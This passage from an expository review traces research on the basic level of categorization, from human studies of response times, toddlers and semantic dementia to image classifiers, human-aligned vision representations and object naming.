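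Michael Mack and Thomas Palmeri put more weight on the length of the display and the order of the trials. In *The Dynamics of Categorization*, Mack (2011) describes the puzzle that people are usually fastest to recognise a dog as a dog, but at a glance are faster to recognise it as an animal. People were faster at the superordinate level when the display lasted less than 30 milliseconds, and faster at the basic level when they had more time to take in detail. Trial order also mattered, as only four repetitions of a superordinate judgement removed the basic-level advantage in a standard task.

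Mack's result suggests that repeating a target helps superordinate judgements more than basic ones, perhaps because people need a few trials to work out what to look for when the target is as varied as "animal". Part of the advantage for "animal" in the Toulouse experiments may therefore come from their long blocks. Macé and colleagues had argued that repetition should make any privileged level stand out more clearly.

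Mack and Palmeri also objected to inferring the order of mental stages from the speed of responses. A person may gather evidence for "animal" and "dog" at the same time and reach one decision sooner because its evidence is clearer. Fast responses to "animal" therefore do not prove that people pass through a superordinate stage on the way to "dog", nor did the fast responses to "chair" in 1976 prove that people infer "furniture" from "chair".

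### Toddlers and patients

Studies of young children provide evidence that does not depend on response times. In one type of study, an experimenter puts small toys in front of a child and records the order in which the child touches them. A child who touches several animals and then several vehicles appears to treat them as two groups. Using this method, Jean Mandler and her colleagues found that children between 18 and 30 months old had broad categories of animals and vehicles but did not clearly distinguish the basic categories within them.

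This seems to conflict with the 1976 experiment in which three-year-olds were much better at matching two cats than a cat and a dog. But those children had to pick things of the same kind, and a child can know that cats and dogs differ from cars without thinking cats and dogs are the same kind. The experiment also never required them to tell cats from dogs.

Babies can make finer distinctions in other tasks. In 1993, Paul Quinn and his colleagues reported that three- to four-month-old infants who had seen a series of cats looked longer at a dog than at a new cat. Mandler distinguished this perceptual ability from understanding what sort of thing an animal is. The distinction may be right, but it means that which level comes first in infancy depends on whether the test measures what babies can see or how they group things.

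Semantic dementia, a progressive brain disease that erodes knowledge of what words mean and what objects are, provides a different test. Hodges, Graham and Patterson (1995), in *Charting the progression in semantic dementia*, followed a patient, JL, for two years. At the first test, JL could still list animals and household items just within the normal range, but could name almost no breeds of dog. If people could reach general knowledge only through more specific knowledge, losing the specific knowledge should have impaired the general knowledge too.

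JL's difficulty was with subordinate categories. Rogers and Patterson (2007), in *Object categorization*, found that patients could also be worse at the basic level than at the superordinate one. A conference poster from the same line of research, *A basic-level disadvantage for speeded category-verification* by Rogers, Watling and colleagues, describes the method. Nine patients saw a word such as "kingfisher", "bird" or "animal" for one second and then judged whether it matched a picture. Healthy people of the same age were fastest and most accurate with basic names.

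The patients had no time limit. The two with mild dementia still did best with basic names, but the six with severe dementia did reliably better with general names. As a group, the patients were no worse than healthy people at the general level. This is strong evidence that people can know something is an animal without knowing that it is a bird. It is weaker evidence about the order in which healthy people recognise things, since a damaged memory may work differently.

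### A network that learns broad distinctions first

Timothy Rogers and James McClelland offered an explanation of these findings in their 2004 book *Semantic Cognition*. They used a parallel distributed processing model, an artificial neural network that represents each object as a pattern of activity across many simple units, with similar patterns for similar objects. The network has no stored taxonomy and no level marked as basic.

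At the start of training, the network's connections are weak and random, so it represents a canary, a salmon and an oak in nearly the same way. For each example, it predicts the object's properties, and the training procedure adjusts the connections slightly to reduce the error. Some properties go together across many examples. Animals, for instance, move and have skin, while plants have roots. Many examples therefore change the connections in the same direction, and the network's patterns for animals and plants separate early. Fewer examples help to separate birds from fish, so that happens later. The network learns to distinguish a canary from a robin last.

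This order resembles the one Mandler found in toddlers, but it seems to predict that children should also say "animal" before "bird". The account avoids this prediction by treating names as something the network learns to attach to the patterns. Whatever it learns about naming one object carries over to objects with similar patterns:

- Calling a canary "bird" helps the network name robins and sparrows, because they have similar patterns and the same name.
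- Calling it "canary" also makes the network more likely to call a robin "canary", which is wrong and has to be corrected.
- Calling it "animal" helps with other birds but does little for fish or dogs, because their patterns are too different.

The network therefore learns basic names fastest and activates them most strongly.

When the trained network recognises a canary, its pattern of activity first becomes similar to the patterns of animals in general, and only later to those of birds. "Animal" therefore starts to become active earlier, but "bird" rises faster once it starts and overtakes it. To use invented numbers, suppose that the activation of "animal" after t steps is 2(t − 10) and that of "bird" is 5(t − 20), with negative values counted as zero. After 25 steps, "animal" is ahead by 30 to 25. But if a response requires an activation of 60, "bird" reaches that level after 32 steps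 and "animal" after 40.

This led to a new prediction that the basic-level advantage should reverse if people have to answer sooner than they normally would. In the experiment on the poster, healthy people heard four evenly spaced beeps and had to respond exactly on the last one. The experimenters set the deadline at each person's usual time for basic names, then 250 and 400 milliseconds earlier. The advantage of basic over general names disappeared and then reversed. Rogers and Patterson reported that the theory had predicted this result, so it supports the theory better than findings that were already known when the theory was fitted to them.

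The same network can explain why patients lose specific names before general ones. "Animal" applies to a wide range of patterns, "bird" to a narrower range and "canary" to a very narrow one. Slight damage can move the pattern for a canary out of the range for "canary" while leaving it in the range for "bird". More severe damage moves it out of the range for "bird" too, but it may still be in the range for "animal".

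The theory thus reconciles the usual advantage for basic names with its reversal under time pressure, the survival of general knowledge in dementia and toddlers' broad early categories. It also fits Macé's finding that people detect dogs quickly when there are no other animals, because a rough pattern is then enough. It does not by itself explain why four repetitions matter. Because the modellers choose the examples and properties, they also determine much of the similarity that produces the basic level. Wingfield, van Hoef and Connell (2024) note in *A Linguistic–Sensorimotor Model of the Basic‐Level Advantage in Category Verification* that critics have questioned the psychological validity of such models, and that models of how infants form concepts may not scale up to an adult's knowledge.

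### Repeating the name-and-picture task

*The effects of sensorimotor and linguistic information on the basic-level advantage* (van Hoef, Connell and Lynott, 2023) is the strongest modern replication. The researchers preregistered four studies, publishing their predictions and planned analyses in advance. One study reanalysed the data of another, so there were three separate groups of participants. People read a category name for one second, saw a picture half a second later and judged whether it belonged to the category.

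The first two experiments used 72 pictures, each with three correct names, such as "Labrador", "dog" and "animal". The third used 132 different pictures. Each person saw a given picture with only one of its names. In the table, the extra times are relative to basic names, and the percentages are estimates from the statistical model.

| Experiment | People | Extra time, subordinate | Extra time, superordinate | Correct, subordinate | Correct, basic | Correct, superordinate |
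|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 30 | 37 ms | 84 ms | 93.9% | 97.7% | 91.8% |
| Online, same pictures | 25 | 36 ms | 106 ms | 98.6% | 97.9% | 91.2% |
| Online, new pictures | 43 | 32 ms | 53 ms | 96.0% | 97.6% | 91.8% |

People were faster and more accurate with basic names than with superordinate names every time. The advantage over subordinate names was smaller. In the laboratory, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in speed ran from about 8 to 66 milliseconds. In the first online experiment, people were no more accurate with basic names than with subordinate ones.

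Unlike in the 1976 verification task, some of the false names were close to the truth, such as "cow" before a picture of a buffalo. People were also slowest with superordinate names, whereas in 1976 they were slowest with subordinate ones. The longer pause before the picture may explain this change. People had a second and a half after the word appeared to think of what a Labrador looks like, compared with half a second after hearing the name in 1976.

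The pictures showed single objects on a white background, which favours the basic level. Gregory Murphy and Edward Wisniewski found in 1989 that the basic level's advantage over the superordinate level shrinks when objects appear in scenes. The replication therefore does not contradict the results from Toulouse, which came from brief views of natural scenes.

Ferry, Heywood and colleagues (2024), in *Is it a dog or an animal?*, also found a basic-level advantage, with 30 people responding faster after basic names than after superordinate ones. They expected superordinate names to require more mental effort and so enlarge people's pupils, but in 60 other people who only looked and listened, pupils were larger after basic names. The two levels may not differ in effort as expected, or pupil size may reflect something else, such as interest.

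Ji, Luo and colleagues (2023) tracked the eye movements of 31 Chinese learners of English as they read sentences containing words at different levels (*A comparative study of the cognitive load of basic-level category*). Basic-level words were the easiest to read, by measures such as how long and how often the readers fixated. But reading is weaker evidence about categorisation than a picture task, because basic-level words tend to be short and familiar.

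In a preregistered experiment by Wingfield and colleagues, 30 people saw a category name followed by a series of 40 pictures, and pressed a key only for members of the category. They were again more accurate at the basic level. The target was repeated, as in the Toulouse task, but the pictures stayed visible for up to a second and the main result concerned accuracy, not speed. Some of the errors may also reflect disagreement about the category rather than slow or unclear perception, since people were reluctant to count a yacht as a vehicle.

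### Levels or overlap

The basic-level advantage over superordinate names is well replicated in tasks where people read or hear a name and then have time to look at a picture. Replication doesn't show that the advantage comes from discrete levels, however. Van Hoef and colleagues tested an alternative explanation, that people respond faster and more accurately the more a category and its member have in common in experience and language.

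They measured experience with ratings of about 40,000 concepts on 11 scales. Six scales cover the senses, including hearing, smell and sensations inside the body, and five cover actions with the hands, feet, mouth, head and torso. Each concept has a list of 11 numbers, and the distance between two concepts is one minus the cosine of the angle between their lists. This sensorimotor distance is 0.01 between "dog" and "animal" and 0.24 between "dog" and "spaghetti". They calculated linguistic distance with the same formula, using counts of how often words occur near each other in 200 million words of British subtitles. The linguistic distance is 0.23 between "dog" and "animal" and 0.46 between "dog" and "spaghetti".

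They then compared statistical models using Bayes factors. A Bayes factor of 10 means that the data are ten times as probable under one model as under the other. The table shows which model did better in each study and by what factor. "Overlap" is the best model based on the distances, and "levels" is a model that used only the name's level (subordinate, basic or superordinate). In the reanalysis, the levels model also included typicality ratings.

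| Study | Speed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Overlap, 4.7 | Levels, 165 |
| Reanalysis of the laboratory data | Overlap, 118,000 | Levels, 9.7 |
| Online, same pictures | Overlap, 6.2 | Levels, 7.9 million |
| Online, new pictures | Overlap, 36,000 | Overlap, 324 billion |

Overlap therefore predicted speed at least as well as the levels did, though the factor of 6.2 fell short of the 10 that the researchers had required for that experiment. It predicted accuracy better than the levels did only in the last experiment. Despite the large factors, neither model explained much of people's behaviour. In the laboratory, the levels and the sensorimotor distance each accounted for only about 1% of the variation in response times.

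The largest factor for speed needs particular caution. For the reanalysis, the researchers assumed that people think of a typical dog as "dog" but of a less typical one by its specific name. They tried ten cut-offs for the distance in language at which the name should change, and chose the one that best fitted the response times. They then compared this model with the levels model on the same response times, which gave their model an advantage.

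The usual effect of typicality was also absent from that analysis. Ratings of how typical an object was did not predict whether people would be faster with its basic or its subordinate name. People confirmed "tree" faster than "fir", although a fir was among the less typical items, and "eagle" faster than "bird", although an eagle was among the most typical. Nearly all the items were fairly typical, with average ratings between 3.42 and 5 on a five-point scale, so few were as atypical as a penguin is among birds.

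The last experiment replaced the assumed names with data on what people call each picture. If 67% call a picture "dog" and 33% call it "poodle", its distance from a category name is the average of the distances for "dog" and "poodle", weighted by those percentages. With this change, adding word co-occurrence to sensorimotor distance improved predictions of both speed and accuracy. People were up to 133 milliseconds slower at the greatest sensorimotor distance and up to 96 milliseconds slower at the greatest distance in language.

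In the original analyses of their first two experiments, Van Hoef and colleagues assumed that people call every picture of a dog "dog". This set the distance between the category "dog" and any such picture to zero, so the measure automatically favoured the basic level. The naming percentages in the last experiment are a better input, but they still reflect people's preference for basic names. The results show that continuous distances can replace three discrete levels once that preference is known, but they don't explain where the preference comes from. The researchers also did not directly compare overlap with theories based on shared features, such as Murphy's idea that basic categories are both informative and distinctive.

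Wingfield and colleagues avoided part of this problem by using a computer model with no built-in taxonomy. It links words that tend to occur together and places concepts in a space based on the sensorimotor ratings. A category name activates nearby words and concepts. When a picture of a Labrador follows, the model activates "Labrador", then outputs "yes" if the total activation is high enough. The researchers scored the model on how well its activation separated true pairs from false ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They adjusted its settings on items from the earlier experiments, then tested it on new items without changing the settings again.

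| Version of the model, new items | Basic names | Superordinate names |
|---|---|---|
| Language and sensorimotor ratings | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Language only | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Sensorimotor ratings only | 0.71 | 0.72 |

The full model's gap of about 0.08 was close to the 0.07 found in people, but sensorimotor ratings alone produced no basic-level advantage. Those ratings had produced a clear advantage with the earlier items (0.74 against 0.54), so the source of the advantage depends on which objects and categories an experiment uses.

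The researchers left out subordinate names because the model represents a picture of a Labrador by the concept "Labrador" and would have matched that name to itself. If only closeness matters, the most specific correct name should always score highest, as it does when one counts only the features that a category's members share. The model can explain why "dog" is easier than "animal", but it needs something besides closeness to explain why people prefer "dog" to "Labrador".

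## 2009 to 2026: image classifiers and the level of their labels

A person who sees a photograph of a Labrador can call it "Labrador", "dog" or "animal", and psychologists can ask why "dog" comes so easily. The question makes little sense for an image classifier, because its designers settle the answer in advance. They draw up a list of labels, collect photographs for each one and adjust the network until the correct labels get high scores. If the scores for K labels are z₁ to z_K, the usual rule for turning them into probabilities is

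P(label k) = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j), summed over all K labels.

The network outputs the most probable label on its list. It can't label a Labrador "dog" if the list contains only breeds, or "Labrador" if the list contains "dog" but no breeds.

Designers can still get a broader answer by adding up the probabilities of the narrower labels. Suppose a network gives a blurred photograph of a dog a probability of 0.25 for "teapot" and spreads the other 0.75 over many breeds, none of them above 0.2. Its top label is "teapot", but the breeds together make "dog" three times as probable. The same network can therefore be right at one level and wrong at another, depending on which level the person reading the scores chooses.

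### The labels of ImageNet and ecoset

Most research on classifiers has used labels from ImageNet, a collection of photographs that Jia Deng and colleagues introduced in 2009. Its categories come from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a taxonomy. An annual competition later used 1,000 of these categories, with about 1.28 million training photographs, and this subset became the standard test.

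The 1,000 classes mix basic-level categories with more specific ones. "Banana" and "teapot" are basic-level names, but *Basic Level Categorization Facilitates Visual Object Recognition* (Wang and Cottrell, 2015) counts 118 classes of dog. About one training photograph in nine shows a dog. There are classes for a few kinds of chair, such as barber chair, folding chair and rocking chair, but none for chairs in general, so a kitchen chair has no correct label.

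WordNet does not mark the basic level, and counting steps in its taxonomy does not reveal it. Wang and Cottrell found "wolf" two steps above the bottom of the tree, "dog" five and "fish" nine. Counting from the top works no better, because a specific term like "teddy" can be at the same depth as a general one like "conveyance". Park, Wang and Yu (2025) report in *Free-Grained Hierarchical Visual Recognition* that ImageNet's classes lie 5 to 19 levels deep, and that 30% of them, including "minivan", can be reached by more than one path.

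In 2021 Johannes Mehrer and colleagues published ecoset, an alternative to ImageNet. To target basic-level categories, they chose 565 concrete nouns common in everyday English. They reported that networks trained on ecoset predicted activity in the higher visual areas of the human brain, and people's similarity judgements, better than networks trained on ImageNet did.

### Typicality in the scores

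Image classifiers are trained without typicality ratings. Every photograph of a teapot counts equally as a teapot, as under the classical view. Even so, Brenden Lake and colleagues reported in 2015 that networks trained on ImageNet partly reproduced human typicality rankings. People rated how typical photographs were of categories such as banana and teapot, and the networks tended to respond more strongly with the right label to photographs rated more typical.

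This is a prototype effect, but like the human effects, it is weak evidence for stored prototypes. A label's score also depends on how easily the network can distinguish the picture from pictures of the other 999 classes, so an odd-looking teapot could score low because it resembles a jug.

Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths found that prototype models could rival exemplar models on everyday photographs. For the version of their work published in 2020, they collected more than 500,000 human decisions about 10,000 photographs from ten categories, such as cats and cars. They used neural networks to convert each photograph into a list of numbers, then fed these numbers into both kinds of model. With these inputs, the models predicted people's decisions well.

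The success of the prototype models needs care, because the way a classifier is built may favour them. A network's last step usually computes the score for a label as

z_k = w_k · x + b_k,

where x is the network's embedding of the photograph, and w_k and b_k are numbers learned for that label. Each label has a single list w_k, which every photograph of the category has to match. Training therefore rewards embeddings in which a category forms one compact group, and in such a group the average is a good stand-in for the members. The people whose decisions the models predicted may have remembered cats in some other way.

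### Training with basic-level labels

Wang and Cottrell asked whether a network would learn ImageNet's classes better if it learned basic-level categories first, as children seem to do. They had online workers sort 1,860 WordNet categories into subordinate, basic and superordinate using Rosch's criteria, such as shared shape and shared movements, and settled some disagreements by hand. They trained a network on the resulting 308 basic-level categories and then on the usual 1,000 classes. Each of the 118 dog classes started the second stage with the weights the network had learned for "dog".

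The measure was top-5 accuracy, the share of photographs for which the correct label was among the network's five most probable answers.

| Training before the final stage on 1,000 classes | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 80.13% |
| The same 1,000 classes, for equally long | 81.16% |
| 305 categories chosen at random | 81.17% |
| 308 basic-level categories, without the inherited numbers | 81.48% |
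| 308 basic-level categories, with the inherited numbers | 82.14% |

The headline gain of two percentage points shrinks to one when the comparison network trains for equally long. Basic-level training alone accounts for only 0.3 points of that. The rest came from the inherited numbers, which in effect gave the network information about which of the 1,000 classes belong together. Wang and Cottrell did not try superordinate labels, so the gain may not depend on the basic level in particular. They also measured only accuracy, and a more accurate network does not necessarily categorise more like a person.

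In 2018, Joshua Peterson and colleagues pointed out that a child hears both "dog" and "Dalmatian" for the same animal, whereas ImageNet labels the breeds separately and never groups them as dogs. When they trained networks with labels at several levels for each photograph, the networks reproduced known patterns in how people generalise. Like COBWEB and SLIP, this result shows that a simple mechanism can produce the human pattern. But Peterson's group supplied the levels, and a theory of the basic level would have to explain them.

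### Where networks and people disagree

A network trained only on ImageNet's labels has no particular reason to place a poodle near a terrier. For each photograph, training tries to reduce

loss = −log P(correct label).

The loss on an image of a poodle is the same whether the network assigns the remaining probability to "terrier" or to "teapot". The two breeds end up close together in the network's representation only to the extent that the same visual features help to identify both.

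Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, measured the consequences with an odd-one-out task. A person sees three images and picks the one that differs most from the other two. For a network, the researchers find the pair of images with the most similar embeddings and count the third as the odd one out. Random guessing would match a person's choice a third of the time.

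The test included three types of question. In coarse questions, the three images came from three different categories, so the choice depended on which categories are more alike. In fine questions, all three came from the same category. In boundary questions, two came from one category and the third from another. To keep ImageNet's many dogs and birds from dominating, the researchers merged its classes into 717 broader groups and drew evenly from those. They analysed the answers of 473 people, and five people saw each set of three images.

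The table shows how often several networks agreed with the majority of people. ViT-B (medium-sized) and ViT-L (large) are classifiers trained on ImageNet's labels. DINOv1 has the same design as ViT-B but learned from ImageNet's photographs without labels. SigLIP learned to match images with captions, as CLIP did. The last row shows how often one person agreed with the majority of the others.

| | Coarse | Fine | Boundary |
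|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 36% | 46% | 89% |
| ViT-L | 35% | 41% | 94% |
| DINOv1 | 52% | 63% | 90% |
| SigLIP | 47% | 53% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61% | 61% | 90% |
| One person | 62% | 66% | 89% |

ViT-L did best on the boundary questions and was close to guessing on the coarse ones. It could match photographs of the same kind of thing, but its embeddings contained almost no information about which kinds people consider alike. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) gives the example of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish as the odd one out, but most of the vision models picked the cat, apparently because of the background colour and texture.

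The comparison between ViT-B and DINOv1 suggests that the labels partly explain why classifiers disagree with people. With the same design and the same photographs, DINOv1, which had no labels, agreed with people more often than ViT-B on both the coarse and the fine questions. Their training procedures also differ, so the labels may not explain the whole gap between the two networks.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a vision-language model that answered in words, agreed with the majority about as often as another person would. The failure on coarse questions therefore comes from certain kinds of training, not from neural networks in general.

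### Correcting the networks

Muttenthaler and colleagues then changed the networks to fit human judgements. They used THINGS, a collection of images of 1,854 kinds of object, for which some 12,000 people had given about 4.7 million odd-one-out answers. Training a large network directly on so few images would make it memorise them and lose earlier skills, so the researchers worked in three steps.

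First, they turned a large version of SigLIP into a "teacher" by fitting a linear transformation to its embeddings:

x′ = Wx + b.

This stretches, rotates and shifts the embedding space without changing the network itself. The teacher's agreement with people on THINGS rose from 44% to 62%, out of a best possible score of about 67%. Much of the information behind human judgements must already have been in SigLIP's embeddings, but with too little weight.

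Second, the teacher sorted ImageNet's photographs into 500 clusters and judged ten million sets of three, each with two photographs from one cluster and one from another. Its judgements took the form of probabilities. If S(a, b) is the similarity of images a and b, the probability that they are the closest pair among i, j and k is

exp(S(a, b)) / [exp(S(i, j)) + exp(S(i, k)) + exp(S(j, k))].

Third, the researchers trained other networks to give the same probabilities as the teacher, with a penalty for moving far from their original settings.

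Agreement on the coarse questions rose to between 66% and 69% for every network, including ViT-L. This is higher than the figure for a single person, because a person's choice includes quirks that disappear in a majority. Agreement on the fine questions rose less, and for DINOv1 it did not rise at all. In ViT-B, photographs from the same basic category moved closer together, those that shared only a superordinate category moved somewhat closer, and those from different superordinate categories moved apart. Lizards, which had been near some plants and fruits, joined the other animals.

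Human judgements explain only part of the improvement. The researchers also ran the procedure without the first step, so that the networks copied an uncorrected SigLIP. ViT-B's agreement on coarse questions then rose from 36% to 56%, compared with 68% under the full procedure. DINOv1's rose from 52% to 56%, compared with 66% under the full procedure, so human judgements accounted for most of its improvement.

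The corrected networks were also better at learning a new category from a single photograph, with higher accuracy in 32 of 40 comparisons. On a set of photographs chosen because they mislead classifiers, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. Arranging categories more as humans do thus seems to help with new material, as the designers of category utility would have expected.

The 2024 preprint by Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues uses the same questions to compare networks trained on ecoset with networks trained on ImageNet. Across four network designs and three types of question, each dataset wins six of the twelve comparisons, although the text describes the ecoset networks as less human-like in most settings. Averaged over the four designs, ecoset leads on coarse questions by 44% to 40%, and ImageNet leads on boundary questions by 72% to 63%. But all the photographs in the test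 came from ImageNet, so the networks trained on it had already learned many of the boundaries being tested. The results give only weak support to the idea that basic-level labels make a network more human-like, and they do not show that such labels make it less so.

### Eight classes

Muttenthaler and colleagues blamed ecoset's results on its smaller number of classes. Ecoset's photographs also differ from ImageNet's. Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, tested the effect of the number of classes more directly by keeping ImageNet's photographs and changing only the labels.

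The new labels came from the embeddings of a pretrained network, such as CLIP. Principal component analysis, a standard technique, finds the direction in which the embeddings vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. In CLIP's embeddings, the first direction separates natural things from manufactured ones. The second runs from large cats to fruit on branches.

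Mehta and Bonner split all the photographs at the median of each direction, so n directions give 2ⁿ classes. With three directions, there are eight classes, and a photograph above the median on the first, below it on the second and above it on the third gets the code 101. With CLIP's embeddings, each of the eight classes contained between 94,000 and 221,000 photographs.

They then trained new networks from scratch on 2 to 64 such classes, and an otherwise identical network on the original 1,000. To compare a network with people, they calculated how different each pair of images was for the network and for people, ranked the pairs by difference, and checked whether the two rankings agreed. Only the order matters, so if people's differences are 0.2 for chair and sofa, 0.8 for sofa and banana, and 0.9 for chair and banana, a network with 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6 for the same pairs agrees perfectly.

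The brain data came from eight people who viewed photographs in a scanner and from electrodes in two macaques. In the higher visual areas of both species, networks trained on as few as eight classes fitted the data as well as the 1,000-class network or better. With another method, which weights the network's features separately for each brain measurement, networks trained on eight classes came close to the 1,000-class network, but it took 32 classes to match it.

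The similarity judgements from THINGS gave a clearer result. A network trained on eight classes from CLIP agreed with people better than the 1,000-class network or any ready-made network in the comparison did, including CLIP itself and DINOv3. It beat the 1,000-class network on 82% of the objects. The advantage over 1,000-class training also appeared in three more modern network designs.

The effect of coarse labels depends on where they divide the photographs. When Mehta and Bonner divided them by their raw pixels, which mostly reflect colour and brightness, networks trained on these labels resembled the higher visual areas less than an untrained network did.

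### What the eight classes contain

Mehta and Bonner found that networks trained on 10,000 photographs with coarse labels agreed with people's similarity judgements better than a 1,000-class network trained on a million. But those labels depended on CLIP, which had learned from hundreds of millions of captioned images, and the captions reflect how people talk about objects. A label with eight possible values carries only three bits of information, although the choice of where to draw the category boundaries can carry much more.

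Two further experiments found the same effect with labels that did not come from a trained network. In one, Mehta and Bonner made eight classes from three distinctions: natural or artificial, small enough to hold or larger, and indoor or outdoor. Networks trained on these classes matched the 1,000-class network on the human brain data and beat it on similarity judgements, though they fell slightly short of the networks with labels from CLIP. The other experiment used superordinate categories from WordNet as labels. Networks trained on these needed ten classes to beat the 1,000-class network on similarity judgements and 57 to beat it on the brain data, so eight classes are not always enough.

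The lead over the ready-made networks is less certain. Mehta and Bonner did not test it for statistical significance, and those networks differed from theirs in training data and procedure as well as in labels. The comparison also used each network's embeddings unmodified. A linear transformation raised SigLIP's agreement with THINGS by 17 percentage points, so a low score can mean that the embeddings give the relevant information too little weight, not that they lack it.

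THINGS also favours broad distinctions. Three objects drawn at random from its 1,854 will usually belong to quite different categories, such as a gorilla, an engine and a stick of asparagus, which is why Muttenthaler and colleagues describe its judgements as reflecting coarse distinctions. Mehta and Bonner averaged each network's responses over all the photographs of an object, which removes differences between one chair and another. A network that separates animals, food and vehicles well will score highly on such a test even if it confuses retrievers with setters.

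Despite these limits, the result bears on the basic level because none of the eight classes corresponds to a category like "chair" or "dog". All eight are broader than anything Rosch and her colleagues called basic, and broader than many of their superordinates. A network can therefore learn to arrange objects much as people do without learning a basic-level label. In 2021 Seoyoung Ahn, Gregory Zelinsky and Gary Lupyan had already reported that superordinate labels make networks more human-like. Both findings fit the account of Rogers and McClelland, in which networks learn the broadest distinctions first.

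But agreement about similarity doesn't establish a preferred level. Rosch's group located the basic level by finding where the rise in shared attributes slows sharply, and an overall correlation across 1,854 objects can't show that. The eight-class network also can't name a chair, so its results don't show whether a system that has to learn names would do best with "chair".

### When finer labels help

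Finer labels are sometimes better even when the task is coarse. Pirovano, Milanesio and colleagues (2025), in *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training*, cite a network that was trained on specific skin diseases and then separated benign from malignant lesions as well as dermatologists did. To find out when this works, they trained small networks to sort photographs into two groups. One network learned only the two groups, while the other learned the narrower classes within them and the researchers added up its probabilities for each group.

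The fine-grained loss splits into two parts:

loss on narrow classes = loss on broad groups + loss within the group.

Suppose a network gives a photograph of a cat a probability of 0.5 for "cat", 0.3 for "dog" and 0.2 for "truck". The loss on narrow classes is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. The loss on broad groups is −ln 0.8, or 0.22, because "cat" and "dog" together make "animal" 80% probable. The other 0.47 of the narrow-class loss comes from uncertainty about which animal it is. A network trained on narrow classes has to reduce both parts, though only the broad-group loss counts in the test.

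Training on the finer labels helped when there were few photographs for the size of the network, since it kept the network from relying on an accidental difference between the groups. With more photographs, it became a hindrance. The effect also depended on the grouping. The finer labels never helped with tasks like separating vehicles from animals, where wheels and paws are enough and learning to tell cats from dogs adds little. They helped consistently when the groups cut across natural categories, as when the network had to separate cats and trucks from dogs and cars. Grouping mattered in the same way in larger networks, but the effect of the amount of data was more complicated there.

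These results are compatible with those of Mehta and Bonner, because Pirovano and colleagues measured accuracy and did not compare the networks with people. Both sets of results also indicate that a network can learn a broad distinction without the narrow ones when the groupings are natural. A medical category such as "malignant", used for the skin lesions, may not be a natural visual grouping.

### Answering at more than one level

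Some recent systems can answer at several levels. Park and colleagues rebuilt part of ImageNet as a taxonomy with 20 categories at the top, 127 in the middle and 505 at the bottom. They call the top level "basic", after Rosch, but it includes both "dog" and "vehicle", which was a superordinate category in the 1976 experiments. Their system gives the most specific label it can support, so it labels a bald eagle "bald eagle" when the bird is seen close up and "bird" when it is distant.

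One rule for deciding how far down the label hierarchy to go is to stop when the network's confidence becomes too low. Another is to stop when the answers at different levels contradict each other, for example when the best specific label is a kind of dog and the best general one is "bird". In a comparison of the two, the second rule gave correct answers more reliably, and those answers were more specific.

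Xie, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model*, built a classifier that gives an image two labels, such as "dog" and "Tibetan mastiff", and explains each using features at a matching level of detail. They argue that people find a specific label easier to follow when a basic-level one comes first. Where a dataset had only specific labels, they asked the language model GPT-4 to group them, so those broader labels came indirectly from human usage. A further training step discouraged contradictory pairs such as "golden retriever" and "cat".

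Park's rule resembles the entry level in that the label depends on the particular object and on how well the system can see it. But it differs from how people name objects they see clearly. Tanaka and Taylor's dog experts mostly said "dog" even for breeds they knew, whereas a system that always gives the most specific label it can support would have labelled a collie "collie".

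## 2013 to 2026: what people and vision-language models call an object

A vision-language model can answer with any word, so experimenters can ask it to name pictured objects, as Rosch and her colleagues asked students to do in 1976. To judge its answers, they need to know what people call the same objects. The students nearly always gave basic-level names, but each picture they saw stood for one category in a carefully chosen set. People agree less about what to call the objects in photographs of everyday scenes, which are less orderly.

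### Everyday names for ImageNet's categories

Computer scientists took up the question because classifiers were starting to produce correct labels that hardly anyone would use. A classifier trained on ImageNet's categories might label an animal *Grampus griseus* when most people would say "dolphin". In *From Large Scale Image Categorization to Entry-Level Categories*, Ordonez, Deng and colleagues (2013) took 500 specific ImageNet categories and, for each one, asked eight people to name what they saw in ten photographs. For 447 of the categories, at least three of the eight gave the same name.

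Some of the names people used were not above the specific category in any taxonomy. They called the rhea, a large South American bird, an ostrich, and they called a marmot a squirrel. A program that only moves up the taxonomy from a specific label would never produce these names.

Ordonez and colleagues nevertheless tried such a program first. For a specific category v, it considers v and every category above it, and picks the word w with the highest value of

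φ(w) − λ · ψ(w, v).

Here φ(w) is the logarithm of how often the word occurs on the web, and ψ(w, v) is its distance from v in the taxonomy. Suppose φ is 5 for *Grampus griseus*, 15 for "dolphin" and 18 for "animal", and the distances are 0, 2 and 8. With λ = 1 the scores are 5, 13 and 10, so the program outputs "dolphin". With λ = 0.1 it outputs "animal", and with λ = 10 it outputs *Grampus griseus*. The researchers set λ by comparing the results with names given by people.

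The program agreed with people 37% of the time. It mistakenly called a whinchat, a small bird, a "chat", presumably because that word is common for other reasons. A second program, which learned from a million captioned photographs, agreed only 21% of the time. It tended to name the surroundings, such as "water" for snorkelling and "flower" for a bee. In 1958, Brown had doubted that word frequency could explain why people prefer one name to another. The 37% agreement suggests that frequency helps somewhat to predict the name but leaves most of the choices unexplained.

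### Thirty-six names for one object

In *Object Naming in Language and Vision*, Silberer, Zarrieß and Boleda (2020) studied how much names vary for a single object, which eight people naming a whole category cannot show. They collected about 36 names for each of 25,000 objects in everyday photographs, a dataset they called ManyNames. People saw the object marked with a red box and typed the first name that came to mind. For one cake, 53% wrote "cake" and 19% "food", while others wrote "bread", "burger" or "dessert". In an older study that used a simple drawing of a cake, 83% said "cake".

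Some of this disagreement arose because people accidentally named the wrong thing, such as the ball beside a bear or the man wearing a suit. Silberer, Zarrieß and colleagues (2020, *Humans Meet Models on Object Naming*) made a second version of the dataset by having other people check the names and removing those that were wrong or referred to something else. The table shows what was left.

| Kind of object | Different names per object | Share of answers that were the most common name |
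|---|---|---|
| Animals and plants | 1.3 | 95% |
| Buildings | 2.1 | 83% |
| Household objects | 2.1 | 81% |
| Food | 2.4 | 80% |
| Vehicles | 2.1 | 79% |
| Clothing | 2.4 | 77% |
| People | 3.3 | 65% |
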